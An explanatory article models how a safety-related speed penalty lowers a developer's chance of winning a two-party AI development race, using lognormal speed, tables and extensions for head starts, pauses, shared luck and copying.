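# Safety Work and the Chance of Winning a Two-Party AI Development Race

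## What a two-party race is, and why chance matters

A two-party AI development race is a contest in which two developers work towards the same artificial intelligence (AI) capability and each would gain more by reaching it first. The developers may be companies or countries. The time each needs is the amount of work it has left divided by its speed. People who study AI risk are interested in such races because safety work uses staff, computing power and time that could otherwise go towards reaching the capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). In the model, putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe and delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

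The common fear is that a careful developer will lose to a careless one, so neither will be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race in which every party puts enormous value on being first would probably draw time and resources away from safety research. How well founded the fear is depends partly on how much slowing down lowers a developer's chance of winning, which can be calculated at least roughly.

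Two developers, A and B, are racing to reach the same AI capability. Each faces 24 months of work at typical speed, so neither has a head start (less work left than its rival). A works a little more slowly than B because it spends effort on safety and B does not. A developer's win probability is its chance of reaching the capability first. If A did no extra safety work, each developer would have a win probability of 50%.

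### Speed penalty and safety tax

The speed penalty, written δ, is the fraction by which safety effort lowers a developer's speed. At δ = 5%, A works at 95% of the speed it would otherwise have.

This is only one part of the safety tax, which is everything a developer gives up to make its system safer. Many writers call it the "alignment tax", where alignment means making a system pursue what people intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, counts extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates worse performance, the cost of development and the time it takes to get a system ready for release. This distinction matters because some parts of the tax barely affect the race. A system that produces two answers to every question and keeps the better one needs twice the computing power to run,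 a 100% tax by that essay's measure, yet it might be ready on the same day as a system without the safeguard. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates competing on date, cost and performance.

Money and computing power still matter indirectly, because chips running safety tests can't also run the experiments that bring the capability closer. To that extent, the wider tax becomes a speed penalty.

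### What counts as winning

People define the finish line of an AI race differently. In the narrowest, technical sense, the winner is the first developer whose system can do a specified task, such as carry out AI research without human help. A company may care more about a lasting commercial lead, and a government about a national one. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), US national security circles see the contest with China as a sprint to be the first country with AGI. Its author thinks a marathon to spread AI is a better description. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five separate races between the two countries, including the race to AGI.

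People disagree about how much being first is worth. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI with older technologies. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but every developed country has electricity today and the balance of power did not change. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not; there was no slightly worse bomb that could destroy half a city. The essay argues that AI resembles the nuclear case only if a system at some threshold begins improving itself so fast that a rival a few months behind has no time to catch up. An article in Lawfare also argues that a temporary lead between the United States and China would bring little reward, since digital technology is comparatively easy to copy.

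That "only if" is probably too strong. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies and found that an early lead can also become entrenched through ordinary economic feedback: wide use of a system generates data for improving it, and the revenue pays for more hardware. Depending on the assumptions, the follower catches up or a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so the result shows that such dominance is possible but does not forecast it.

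To calculate the odds, we only need to choose one capability and call the first developer to reach it the winner. If Lawfare's view is right, the same calculation applies to each milestone along the way, and losing one matters less.

Restricting the race to two parties is also a simplification. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend it for a race between states by arguing that very few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. But it leaves out the fact that a country with several leading companies has several chances of an early breakthrough.

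### The race without luck

Suppose first that speed is perfectly predictable. B needs 24 months. A works at 95% of B's speed, so it needs 24 / 0.95 = 25.3 months. The arrival gap, the time between the dates on which the two developers reach the capability, is about five and a half weeks. (A would arrive on the same date if it worked at full speed and then held its system back for five and a half weeks of testing.)

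So A loses every time, because nothing in the set-up is left to chance. Its win probability falls from 50% to zero. Even at δ = 0.1%, when A finishes only about 18 hours late after two years of work, it is certain to lose. On this view, any penalty guarantees a loss against an equal rival, and a developer that cares mostly about being first should do no safety work that slows it down.

The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes this jump as a cliff. In its opening model, two players have equal resources, and whoever puts more into capabilities wins. A player who is just behind can then go from certain defeat to victory by moving a tiny part of its budget from safety to capabilities, so almost any increase in risk looks worth taking. The essay then rejects this model as too simple, because a developer that spends less on capabilities might get lucky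 and deploy first. It also points out that a well-known formal model of AI races, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a very similar cliff.

### The race with luck

Nobody can predict two years of AI research to within 18 hours. Training runs fail, key people leave, chips arrive late, and ideas that looked unpromising turn out to work. "Luck" here means everything about a developer's speed that an informed observer could not have known before the race.

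Even a crude model of chance changes the result. In this model, each developer is equally likely to be slow (80% of typical speed), typical, or fast (125%), independently of the other. A's 5% penalty still applies, whatever its luck. The table shows the months each developer needs and the winner in each of the nine equally likely cases.

| | B slow (30.0) | B typical (24.0) | B fast (19.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
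| **A slow (31.6)** | B wins | B wins | B wins |
| **A typical (25.3)** | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| **A fast (20.2)** | A wins | A wins | B wins |

With the penalty, A wins three of the nine cases. Without it, A would win the same three and tie in the three on the diagonal, so the penalty only turns ties into defeats. If a tie counts as half a win, A's chance falls from 50% to 33%. The fall is steep because, with only three grades of speed, a third of the cases are ties. Real speeds vary smoothly, so exact ties hardly ever happen, and the penalty makes A lose only the races it would otherwise have won by a very thin margin.

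Calculating how often that happens requires a few tools from statistics. A probability distribution describes the values a quantity might take and how likely each one is; the table used a distribution with three values. The best-known smooth distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which outcomes cluster around a middle value and thin out evenly on both sides. The standard deviation measures its width. About 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the middle, and about 95% within two.

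A bell curve fits speed badly, though, because it allows speeds below zero and treats gaining and losing the same number of units as opposites, when the natural opposite of doubling speed is halving it. Taking the logarithm of speed solves both problems. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so equal proportional changes become equal steps. In natural logarithms, doubling is a step of +0.69 and halving is a step of −0.69. For small changes, the step is close to the percentage change. For example, a 5% slowdown is a step of −0.051.

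Speed is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The speed dispersion, σ, is the standard deviation of that logarithm, given what observers know before the race. If σ is 0.2 for both developers, an illustrative value, one standard deviation of good luck multiplies speed by 1.22, and one of bad luck divides it by 1.22. B's median time, which half of all outcomes fall below, is still 24 months, but in about two races out of three B finishes between 19.6 and 29.3 months.

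A's probability of winning this race is about 43%. Without the penalty, A would win 50 out of 100 races between equals. In roughly 7 of those 50 wins, A would be less than 5.3% faster than B, so the penalty turns them into defeats. The penalty of five and a half weeks is small in a race where either side's finishing date can easily move by five months.

Other ways of adding chance to a race also soften the cliff. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models rivals whose knowledge grows partly at random, so the one behind may overtake the leader. Roussel and colleagues use a different contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts, speeds or arrival dates into win probabilities. When both sides follow the same policy, a capability lead of 0.05 on their scale wins 99% of races if their measure of uncertainty is 0.01, but only 62% if it is 0.1. The cliff returns as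 the uncertainty shrinks to zero, because even the smallest lead then becomes a sure win.

### Why speed might be lognormal

The usual argument for the lognormal is that speed is a product of several factors. A developer's speed might depend on how many experiments it can run in a month, what share of them teach it anything, how much each useful result improves the system, and how much of the staff's time goes on research. Doubling any one of these would double speed, other things equal. The logarithm of speed is then the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve so long as no single one dominates. *The fair reward problem* (2019) applies this reasoning to productivity in general, and adds that more complex processes have more factors to multiply. Four independent factors, each with a standard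 deviation of 0.1 in its logarithm, would together give σ = 0.2, because the squares of the standard deviations add.

The idea has a long history in the study of research. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted publications and found that some individuals produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider spread than in people's speeds at running a mile. Zener (1968) recounts that Shockley deduced from the shape of that spread that productivity is the product of several essentially independent factors. Newer data are mostly consistent with this. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that a lognormal fits researchers' output much better than a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common. *Methods for measuring the citations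 and productivity of scientists across time* (2009), which covers six journals, reports a lognormal for most authors and a heavier tail among the most prolific.

None of this is evidence about AI developers, and applying the numbers to them would be a mistake. Shockley compared different people, whereas a race depends on how far one organisation's speed might differ from what observers expected. In an organisation with hundreds of researchers, much of the difference between individuals also averages out. Project scheduling is a closer comparison. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that the delays of individual activities follow a lognormal distribution.

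The argument can also fail outright. *Log-Normal Waiting Time Widths Characterize Dynamics* (2023) explains that if a process includes one necessary step that happens only rarely, most of the waiting time is spent waiting for that step. A developer that cannot make progress until somebody has one particular idea would be in this position, and multiplying many small factors would describe its progress poorly.

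So lognormal speed is an assumption that needs testing. The heavier tail is probably the lesser worry when the penalty is small and the rivals are equal, because the penalty then changes the winner only in near ties. How often those occur depends on how often the two speeds are close, whereas an extraordinary run of luck decides a race with or without the penalty.

### Relative speed

Which developer finishes first depends only on the ratio of their speeds. A chip shortage that slows both by a tenth delays both but doesn't change the winner. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two speeds, so if the developers' luck is independent, the squares of their dispersions add. With σ = 0.2 for each, the dispersion of relative speed is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

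The same 5% penalty can be severe or slight depending on σ. If σ were only 0.05 for each developer, so that B finished between 22.8 and 25.2 months in two races out of three, A's win probability would drop to 23%. With σ = 0.5, the same range would run from 14.6 to 39.6 months, and A would still win 47% of the time. Decisiveness is how strongly a small advantage in speed or effort raises the win probability, and it is high when dispersion is low.

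How much safety work lowers A's chance of winning therefore depends mainly on the size of the speed penalty and the spread of relative speed. In the example with σ = 0.2, the penalty shifts the logarithm of the speed ratio by 0.051, while one standard deviation of luck shifts it by 0.28, more than five times as much.

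## How a small slowdown changes the odds when speeds vary lognormally

With a penalty of δ = 5% and a dispersion of σ = 0.2, A wins about 43% of races. The formula behind this figure works for any penalty and dispersion, and it follows from the definition of speed and two facts about bell curves.

### Deriving the win probability

A and B have the same amount of work, so A finishes first whenever A is faster.

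B's speed is typical speed multiplied by B's luck. A's speed is typical speed multiplied by A's luck and by (1 − δ). Luck here is a multiplier whose logarithm follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, so a value of 1 means average luck. Typical speed appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves A winning when

(1 − δ) × A's luck > B's luck

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

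ln(B's luck) − ln(A's luck) < ln(1 − δ)

At δ = 5% the right-hand side is −0.051, so A has to be about 5.3% luckier than B just to draw level.

The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference between their means, which is zero here. Its variance is the sum of their variances, so its standard deviation is σ√2, or 0.283 in the example.

The second fact is that every bell curve has the same shape once you measure distances in standard deviations. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, because half the curve lies to the left of the middle. Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) about 0.02, and any spreadsheet will calculate the values in between. A wins when relative luck falls to the left of ln(1 − δ), so

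A's win probability = Φ( ln(1 − δ) / (σ√2) )

In the example, −0.0513 divided by 0.2828 is −0.181, and Φ(−0.181) is 0.428. A wins 42.8% of races and B wins 57.2%.

The formula does not include the 24 months, so a 5% penalty reduces A's chance of winning by the same amount in a six-month race as in a five-year one if σ is the same in both. However, σ may well differ between them.

δ is the share of speed a company loses, which can be much smaller than the share of its research budget it gives up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies whose computing power doubles every six months. If a company halves the share of computing power it gives to capability research, from 50% to 25%, it takes 22.1 months to complete development that would otherwise have taken 18, so δ is only about 19%. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because research in the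 model has diminishing returns (four times the computing power only doubles the pace) and because a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. The model's inputs are assumptions, and different ones would give a different δ.

### The small-penalty rule

For small penalties there is a simpler version that needs no table of Φ. The penalty costs A the slice of the bell curve between ln(1 − δ) and zero, because those are the races in which A would have been slightly the faster developer without the penalty. The slice is narrow, so its area is close to that of a rectangle. Its width is roughly δ. Its height is the height of the curve at the centre, which for a standard deviation of σ√2 is 1/(2σ√π), or 0.28/σ. Multiplying the two gives

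loss in win probability ≈ 0.28 × δ/σ

With δ = 5% and σ = 0.2, the rule gives a loss of 7.1 percentage points, against an exact figure of 7.2.

The height of the curve at the centre measures how common near ties are. With σ = 0.2, the winner of a race between equally matched parties is more than 21% faster than the loser half the time, and a 5% penalty can't change the result of any of those races. Doubling σ spreads the outcomes over twice the range, so half as many races are close enough for the penalty to matter, and the penalty reduces the chance of winning by half as much.

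Economists who study contests work with the same quantity. In their models, a contestant's result is often effort plus noise, and a little extra effort helps only if the contestant was close to the line between winning and losing. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) recounts the result that if one kind of noise has a higher density than another at every quantile (every position in the ranking from unluckiest to luckiest), contestants try harder under it, whatever the number of contestants and prizes. The paper also derives that, for noise with a single symmetric peak, effort is greatest when half of the contestants win a prize, because the borderline contestant is then at the middle of the curve, where density is highest. Two equal developers competing for first place are in much the same position, so a small loss of speed does the most harm to a developer's chances when the race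 is even.

The rule also gives the largest slowdown that keeps A's chance of winning above a chosen level. If A's leaders would accept a fall from 50% to 45%, they can slow down by up to roughly 0.18 × σ. That is about 3.5% if σ is 0.2 and, by the exact formula, about 8.5% if σ is 0.5.

### The odds for different penalties and dispersions

The table gives A's win probability from the exact formula. For each σ, the second column shows how much one standard deviation of good luck speeds up a developer, and the third shows the range that contains B's finishing time in about two-thirds of races.

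| σ | Good luck multiplies speed by | B finishes in (months) | A wins, δ = 1% | A wins, δ = 5% | A wins, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 21.7 to 26.5 | 47.2% | 35.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 19.6 to 29.3 | 48.6% | 42.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 17.8 to 32.4 | 49.1% | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 14.6 to 39.6 | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 8.8 to 65.2 | 49.7% | 48.6% | 47.0% |

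At σ = 0.1, observers understand the race very well, and each developer's two-year schedule is usually right to within about two and a half months. At σ = 0.5, a developer one standard deviation above typical works at 1.65 times typical speed, and one that is one standard deviation below works at 0.61 times. A σ of 1.0 represents near ignorance. The range within two standard deviations puts B's arrival between about three months and nearly fifteen years away. The median is still 24 months, but the average is almost 40 because the slow outcomes take so long.

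A 1% penalty lowers A's chance of winning by less than three percentage points in every row. The effect of a 10% penalty depends almost entirely on σ. It eliminates more than half of A's wins in the top row and about one in seventeen in the bottom row. A's chance of winning depends mainly on the ratio of the penalty to σ, so a 10% penalty at σ = 0.5 lowers it less than a 5% penalty at σ = 0.2.

The essay *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In one of its scenarios, cautious labs do moderately more safety checking than reckless ones and remain slightly behind, but the gap is small enough that random variation and individual breakthroughs might close it.

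The essay also describes how this could go wrong. If the reckless labs pull noticeably ahead, they attract more investment and their better systems speed up their own research, so the gap widens until the cautious labs hardly matter. This is a good objection to treating δ as a fixed number. The formula can accommodate it, but only if δ stands for the whole shortfall in average speed over the race, including the effects of falling behind. If a 5% handicap grew until it had reduced A's average speed by 10%, A's chance at σ = 0.2 would be 35.5% instead of 42.8%. The table therefore overstates A's chance if δ includes only the direct slowdown from safety work.

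### Where the rule fails

The small-penalty rule replaces ln(1 − δ) with −δ, which understates the handicap, and treats the top of the bell curve as flat, which overstates the loss. For penalties of up to 10%, the rule is within half a percentage point of the exact answer as long as δ is no more than half of σ. When δ equals σ, it is usually off by one or two points. For example, at σ = 0.1 and δ = 10%, the rule gives a loss of 28.2 points, while the true loss is 27.2.

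Past that point the flat-top shortcut gives absurd results. At σ = 0.1 and δ = 20%, it gives a loss of 56 points from a starting chance of 50%, which would make A's chance negative. The exact formula gives 5.7%. The first 10% of lost speed lowers A's chance by 27 points and the second by only 17, because A has already lost the close races, and the races it can still win are the less common ones in which it has unusually good luck.

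The other shortcut matters when δ and σ are both large. If A works at half of B's typical speed (δ = 50%) in a race with σ = 1.0, its chance of winning falls by 18.8 percentage points to 31%, while the rule predicts a fall of 14 points. A's chance stays that high more because σ = 1.0 is extreme than because slowing down is harmless.

### How the formula relates to published models

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the same calculation in 1927 to analyse experiments in which people compared two things, such as weights or specimens of handwriting. Later researchers often replaced the normal distribution with the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve has almost the same S-shape and is easier to work with.

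The published models of AI races that come closest to the lognormal formula also use the logistic curve. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, and one that pauses has a safety level of 1. The racer's advantage is the difference, 0.15, which their contest function divides by a measure of uncertainty. Their formula gives a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival an 18% chance of winning when the uncertainty is 0.1, and a 32% chance when it is 0.2. For small advantages, pausing lowers the chance of winning by about 0.25 times the advantage divided by the uncertainty, which is the small-penalty rule with a slightly different constant.

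They define uncertainty differently, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Such doubt would ordinarily lower both sides' chances of ever winning. In their formula, however, the two chances always add up to 100% and uncertainty moves them closer to 50%, so in practice it behaves like luck.

Gan applies a logistic contest to arrival dates, in which each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With a 5% penalty and no luck, A arrives 1.26 months after B, which gives A a 47.6% chance in a two-company contest. The lognormal formula gives roughly the same chance at σ = 0.6, but this agreement is not evidence that σ is 0.6. Gan chose the multiplier so that the model's three racing companies would devote half of their computing power to research. The companies in the model also compete for a commercial prize, which a company can win even if it arrives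 second, for example because customers switch.

Replacing the bell curve with a logistic curve of the same standard deviation changes little. The logistic has a slightly sharper peak, so the constant in the small-penalty rule rises from 0.28 to 0.32. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains why such formulas are similar. Several standard models, including patent races, follow from a single tournament in which the highest total of effort and luck wins, and they differ only in how luck is distributed. The lognormal race also fits this tournament model if the total is log speed and luck follows a bell curve.

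That paper also covers contests in which nobody wins if every contestant falls short of a required standard. But under the lognormal formula, one of the two developers always reaches the capability eventually. If there were a 20% chance that the capability was beyond both of them, independent of which was faster, each developer's win probability would shrink by a fifth.

### Whose uncertainty σ measures

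*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how each competitor has to divide its resources between performance and safety. The decision-maker has to choose before knowing how the race will turn out, so σ should measure that person's uncertainty when making the choice. Two people can reasonably use different values of σ for the same race because one of them knows more.

A's leaders will usually be less certain of B's speed than of their own. The formula then needs √(σ_A² + σ_B²) in place of σ√2. If they have a σ of 0.1 for their own speed and 0.3 for B's, the dispersion of relative speed is 0.316, and a 5% penalty leaves A with a 43.6% chance of winning. Nearly all of that uncertainty concerns B, so even if A's leaders could predict their own progress perfectly, A's chance would fall only to 43.2%.

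Learning about B makes a much bigger difference. Suppose A's leaders learn enough to reduce their σ for B from 0.3 to 0.1, and find that the two developers are still level. The same 5% penalty now leaves A with a 35.8% chance of winning. The expected reduction in A's chance from its safety work has more than doubled, from 6.4 percentage points to 14.2.

If A's leaders had instead learned that A was about a third faster than B before the penalty, the penalty would have lowered A's chance of winning only from 97.7% to 94.9%. Averaged over everything they might have learned, a fixed 5% penalty lowers A's chance by 6.4 points, the same as when they knew less. Better information concentrates the loss in the cases where the race turns out to be close, and in those cases they would be much more tempted to cut back on safety.

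This helps to explain the surprising finding in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) that more information about rivals can increase the danger of an AI race. In that model, a team's chance of winning drops suddenly once it falls behind. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that when teams are unsure of one another's capabilities, the drop becomes more gradual, much as it would if luck played a part. Better information reduces that uncertainty and makes the drop sudden again.

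A commenter on the essay doubts that this is much of a problem in practice. The commenter argues that real races mostly lack such cliffs, because people are unsure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value, so a little more information would do little harm. Under the lognormal formula, the harm depends on how much uncertainty there was to begin with. For two evenly matched developers and a 5% penalty, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the loss in the chance of winning from 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 14.2 to 26.6 points. The commenter is probably right about races that are still hard to predict, but less likely to be right about a final stretch in which each side can see where the other stands.

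Overconfidence has a similar effect, even though no one has learned anything. If the evidence justifies a σ of 0.3 but A's leaders are sure they can predict both developers' speeds to within 10%, they will expect a 5% penalty to lower their chance of winning by 14 percentage points. It would actually lower it by about 5, so they might abandon safety work whose real effect on their chances would have been acceptable.

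## Head starts, shared luck and copying

The odds so far apply to two developers that start level, have unrelated luck and learn nothing from each other. Real rivals probably differ in all three ways. One usually has less work left than the other, the same chip shortage can hit both, and each can study what the other releases.

### Head starts

Suppose A has 21 months of work left at typical speed while B still has 24. A now finishes first as long as it works at more than 21/24, or 87.5%, of B's speed. Taking logarithms as before adds one term to the formula, the logarithm of the ratio of work remaining:

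A's win probability = Φ( [ ln(B's work / A's work) + ln(1 − δ) ] / (σ√2) )

The new term is ln(24/21), or 0.134. With σ = 0.3, the standard deviation of relative speed is 0.424. Without a penalty, A's lead is 0.315 standard deviations, and A wins 62% of races. A 5% penalty subtracts 0.051 from 0.134, which lowers A's chance of winning to 58%.

A 12.5% speed penalty cancels A's lead exactly, because A then takes 24 months to do 21 months of work and the race is even. In general, the penalty that makes the race even equals A's lead divided by B's remaining time. A three-month lead therefore offsets a larger penalty closer to the finish. It offsets a 25% penalty if B has 12 months left and A has 9, and a 50% penalty if B has 6 months left and A has 3.

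However, a modest lead barely reduces the effect of a small penalty. The 5% penalty lowers A's chance of winning by 4.7 percentage points when A is three months ahead, compared with 4.8 when the two start level. The effect shrinks substantially only when the lead is large enough to make close races rare. If A had 12 months of work left and B had 24, the penalty would lower A's chance from 94.9% to 93.5%.

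Much the same applies to a developer that is behind. If B has the three-month lead, A wins 37.6% of races without the penalty and 33.2% with it. The essay *Pause from behind* argues that a laggard that cannot win whatever it does might as well pause and make the leader's victory safer. It acknowledges in a footnote that laggards who are not far behind could catch up with some luck. The formula supports this, since a developer three months behind still has a reasonable chance of winning when the finish is two years away.

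### Slowing down and pausing

A speed penalty lengthens all the remaining work, while a pause adds a fixed number of weeks. The difference matters most late in a race, when little work remains and a speed penalty therefore adds little delay.

If A and B are level with 24 months to go and A pauses for six weeks, its median time rises from 24 months to 25.4, as it would under a 5.4% penalty. At σ = 0.3, A's chance of winning falls to about 44.5%. If A takes the same pause when each has only six months of work left, the pause is comparable to a 19% penalty and A's chance falls to about 29%. A 5% slowdown would leave A with 45% in both cases. (These figures keep σ at 0.3 throughout. If σ is lower close to the finish, the late pause hurts more.)

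A six-week pause is also slightly worse for A than a comparable slowdown, a 19% penalty with six months to go, which would leave A with a 31% chance of winning. A needs good luck to win from there, and when it works unusually fast, a proportional slowdown delays it by fewer weeks, while the pause still delays it by six.

The date of a pause matters for another reason if computing power is growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models agreements to pause AI development. In the model, a developer keeps adding chips while it pauses, and its research capacity doubles every year. Under the model's equations, a six-week pause at the start of an 18-month programme delays completion by only about two weeks, because the developer then does all its research with more chips than it would otherwise have had. The same pause just before the end delays completion by the full six weeks. This difference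 depends on the chips arriving on schedule, and Gan acknowledges that slowing down could change how much a developer invests in them. Early pauses therefore cause less delay, but developers can't use them to test the finished system.

### Shared luck

Some luck affects both developers. For example, a published idea or a better programming tool can speed up both. The correlation between their log speeds, ρ, measures how much of their luck they share. It is 0 when their luck is unrelated and 1 when the same events account for all of it.

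With the same σ for both, each developer's luck splits into a common part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part drops out of the difference between their log speeds, which decides the winner. Adding the two remaining variances gives that difference a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

This replaces σ√2 in the formula. With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the standard deviation is 0.224 instead of 0.707, and A wins 41% of races instead of 47%. The table shows A's chance of winning for other correlations.

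| Shared luck (ρ) | Standard deviation of relative log speed | A wins, σ = 0.5, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 45.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 40.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 23.4% |

B's finishing time is equally uncertain in every row, so wide swings in overall progress do not by themselves protect the slower developer. Forecasts of when AI will reach some capability vary enormously, but this does not imply a large σ. A forecaster who has no idea whether the capability is one year away or four may still be confident that the two developers will reach it within a few months of each other, in which case the uncertainty about the date is mostly shared luck.

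Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty works similarly. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by the economist Choi of a two-stage race in which nobody knows the success rate of the first stage. When one firm completes that stage early, its rival benefits too, because the success is evidence that the stage is easy. A surprise that multiplies both developers' remaining work by the same factor does not change the odds.

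If one party is ahead, a surprise that adds the same amount of work to both reduces the leader's chance of winning, because the lead becomes a smaller share of the remaining work. Suppose A has 21 months left and B has 24, and the capability turns out to need 12 more months from each. A is still three months ahead, but the ratio of their remaining times is now 33 to 36. At σ = 0.3, A's chance of winning without a penalty falls from 62% to 58%, and a penalty of 8.3% is enough to cancel the lead.

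Some events help one developer and hurt the other, as when a leading researcher leaves B for A or A buys chips that B wanted. For such events, ρ is negative. At σ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, A would win 47.6% of races with a 5% penalty, slightly more than if the two developers' luck were unrelated.

It is hard to say how much luck frontier developers share. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats improvements in hardware, algorithms and data as benefiting every developer, which would push ρ towards 1, but calls this a simplification because companies can keep some advances to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more computing power for training, with modest contributions from shared algorithms and from techniques that only one developer has. That finding doesn't settle the value of ρ either, because access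 to computing power depends both on shared luck, such as a worldwide chip shortage, and on luck that affects one developer, such as a delay at its data centre.

### Copying the leader

The analysis so far assumes that a developer that works 5% more slowly keeps falling further behind until the race ends. But a laggard can often learn from the leader. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

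A simple model shows what copying does to a steady penalty. Measure progress in months of work at typical speed, and leave luck out for now. B completes one month of work each month and A completes 0.95, so A loses 0.05 months of ground each month, or 0.6 months a year. Now let A also recover 10% of the existing gap each month by learning from B:

next month's gap = 0.9 × this month's gap + 0.05

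While the gap is small, there is little to copy and A loses ground. As it widens, A recovers more each month. The gap stops growing when copying recovers exactly what the penalty costs, which happens when 10% of the gap equals 0.05 months. A's lag therefore approaches half a month and never exceeds it. The general rule is

largest lag = loss of ground per year / catch-up rate per year

or the same with both measured per month. In the example, 0.6 months a year divided by a rate of 1.2 a year (12 times 10%) again gives 0.5 months. The table compares A's lag, in months of work, for different rates of copying.

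| Share of the gap that A recovers each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3.00 | None |
| 3% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a two-year race, slow copying helps only moderately, because the lag has not had time to approach its limit.

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) introduced the idea that the speed of catching up is proportional to the gap. Nelson and Phelps were interested in why better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their model, the best available technology improves at a constant rate, and the technology in use catches up at a speed that depends on the size of the gap and on education. In the long run, both improve at the same rate, and the proportional gap between them stays constant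 but is smaller where people are better educated.

Other economists assume a limit on how far ahead a firm can get. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) sets a maximum distance between two competing firms and has the laggard catch up automatically whenever the leader would exceed it. Earlier papers made similar assumptions to simplify the mathematics, so the popularity of the assumption is not evidence that AI developers behave this way.

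Copying also depends on what the laggard can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of AI competition, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them. This delay matters a great deal when the penalty is small. After two years at δ = 5%, A is only 1.2 months behind. If B releases its systems six months after building them, A has already passed everything B has released and can learn little from B's products. At that rate, A would take ten years to fall six months behind, and copying would start to limit its lag only after that. A might still learn from B's papers, staff who change jobs, or a clever method inside a system less capable than its own.

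Secrecy slows copying too. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* concludes that a meaningful part of the gains in algorithmic efficiency is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that weaker models will still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but a two-year race may end before they do.

### Copying from a careful leader

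If the careful developer is ahead, copying hurts it. In the earlier case, A has 21 months of work left, B has 24, and luck still plays no part. If neither copies, A's 5% penalty shrinks its lead by 0.05 months each month. At that rate, the lead would last five years, so A wins comfortably. If B recovers 10% of the gap each month by copying, it catches up during the nineteenth month and finishes slightly ahead of A.

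Gan shows that a leader is never overtaken if it keeps moving at least as fast as the follower would without copying. The lead shrinks or grows towards a resting point, which is the leader's speed minus the follower's speed without copying, all divided by the catch-up rate. A doesn't meet the condition because it works at 95% of B's speed, which makes the resting point negative.

A leader whose rival depends on copying has much more room. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability, and copying supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops completely, the follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to draw level, because the more it catches up, the less there is left to copy. With constant research speed, the catch-up time is

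ln(1 + u) / c

where c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops.

These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the lead of four to eight months and the catch-up time of roughly 12 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgements, and worked out how much copying they imply. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lead would mean that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would mean 58%. The extra room also disappears when the rivals are alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, since it has more chips than the leader had when it did the same work. A developer facing a rival like B therefore can't count on a six-month lead to cover a six-month pause. (Some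 models let the leader choose when to wait, which is a separate question.)

### When copying does not change the winner

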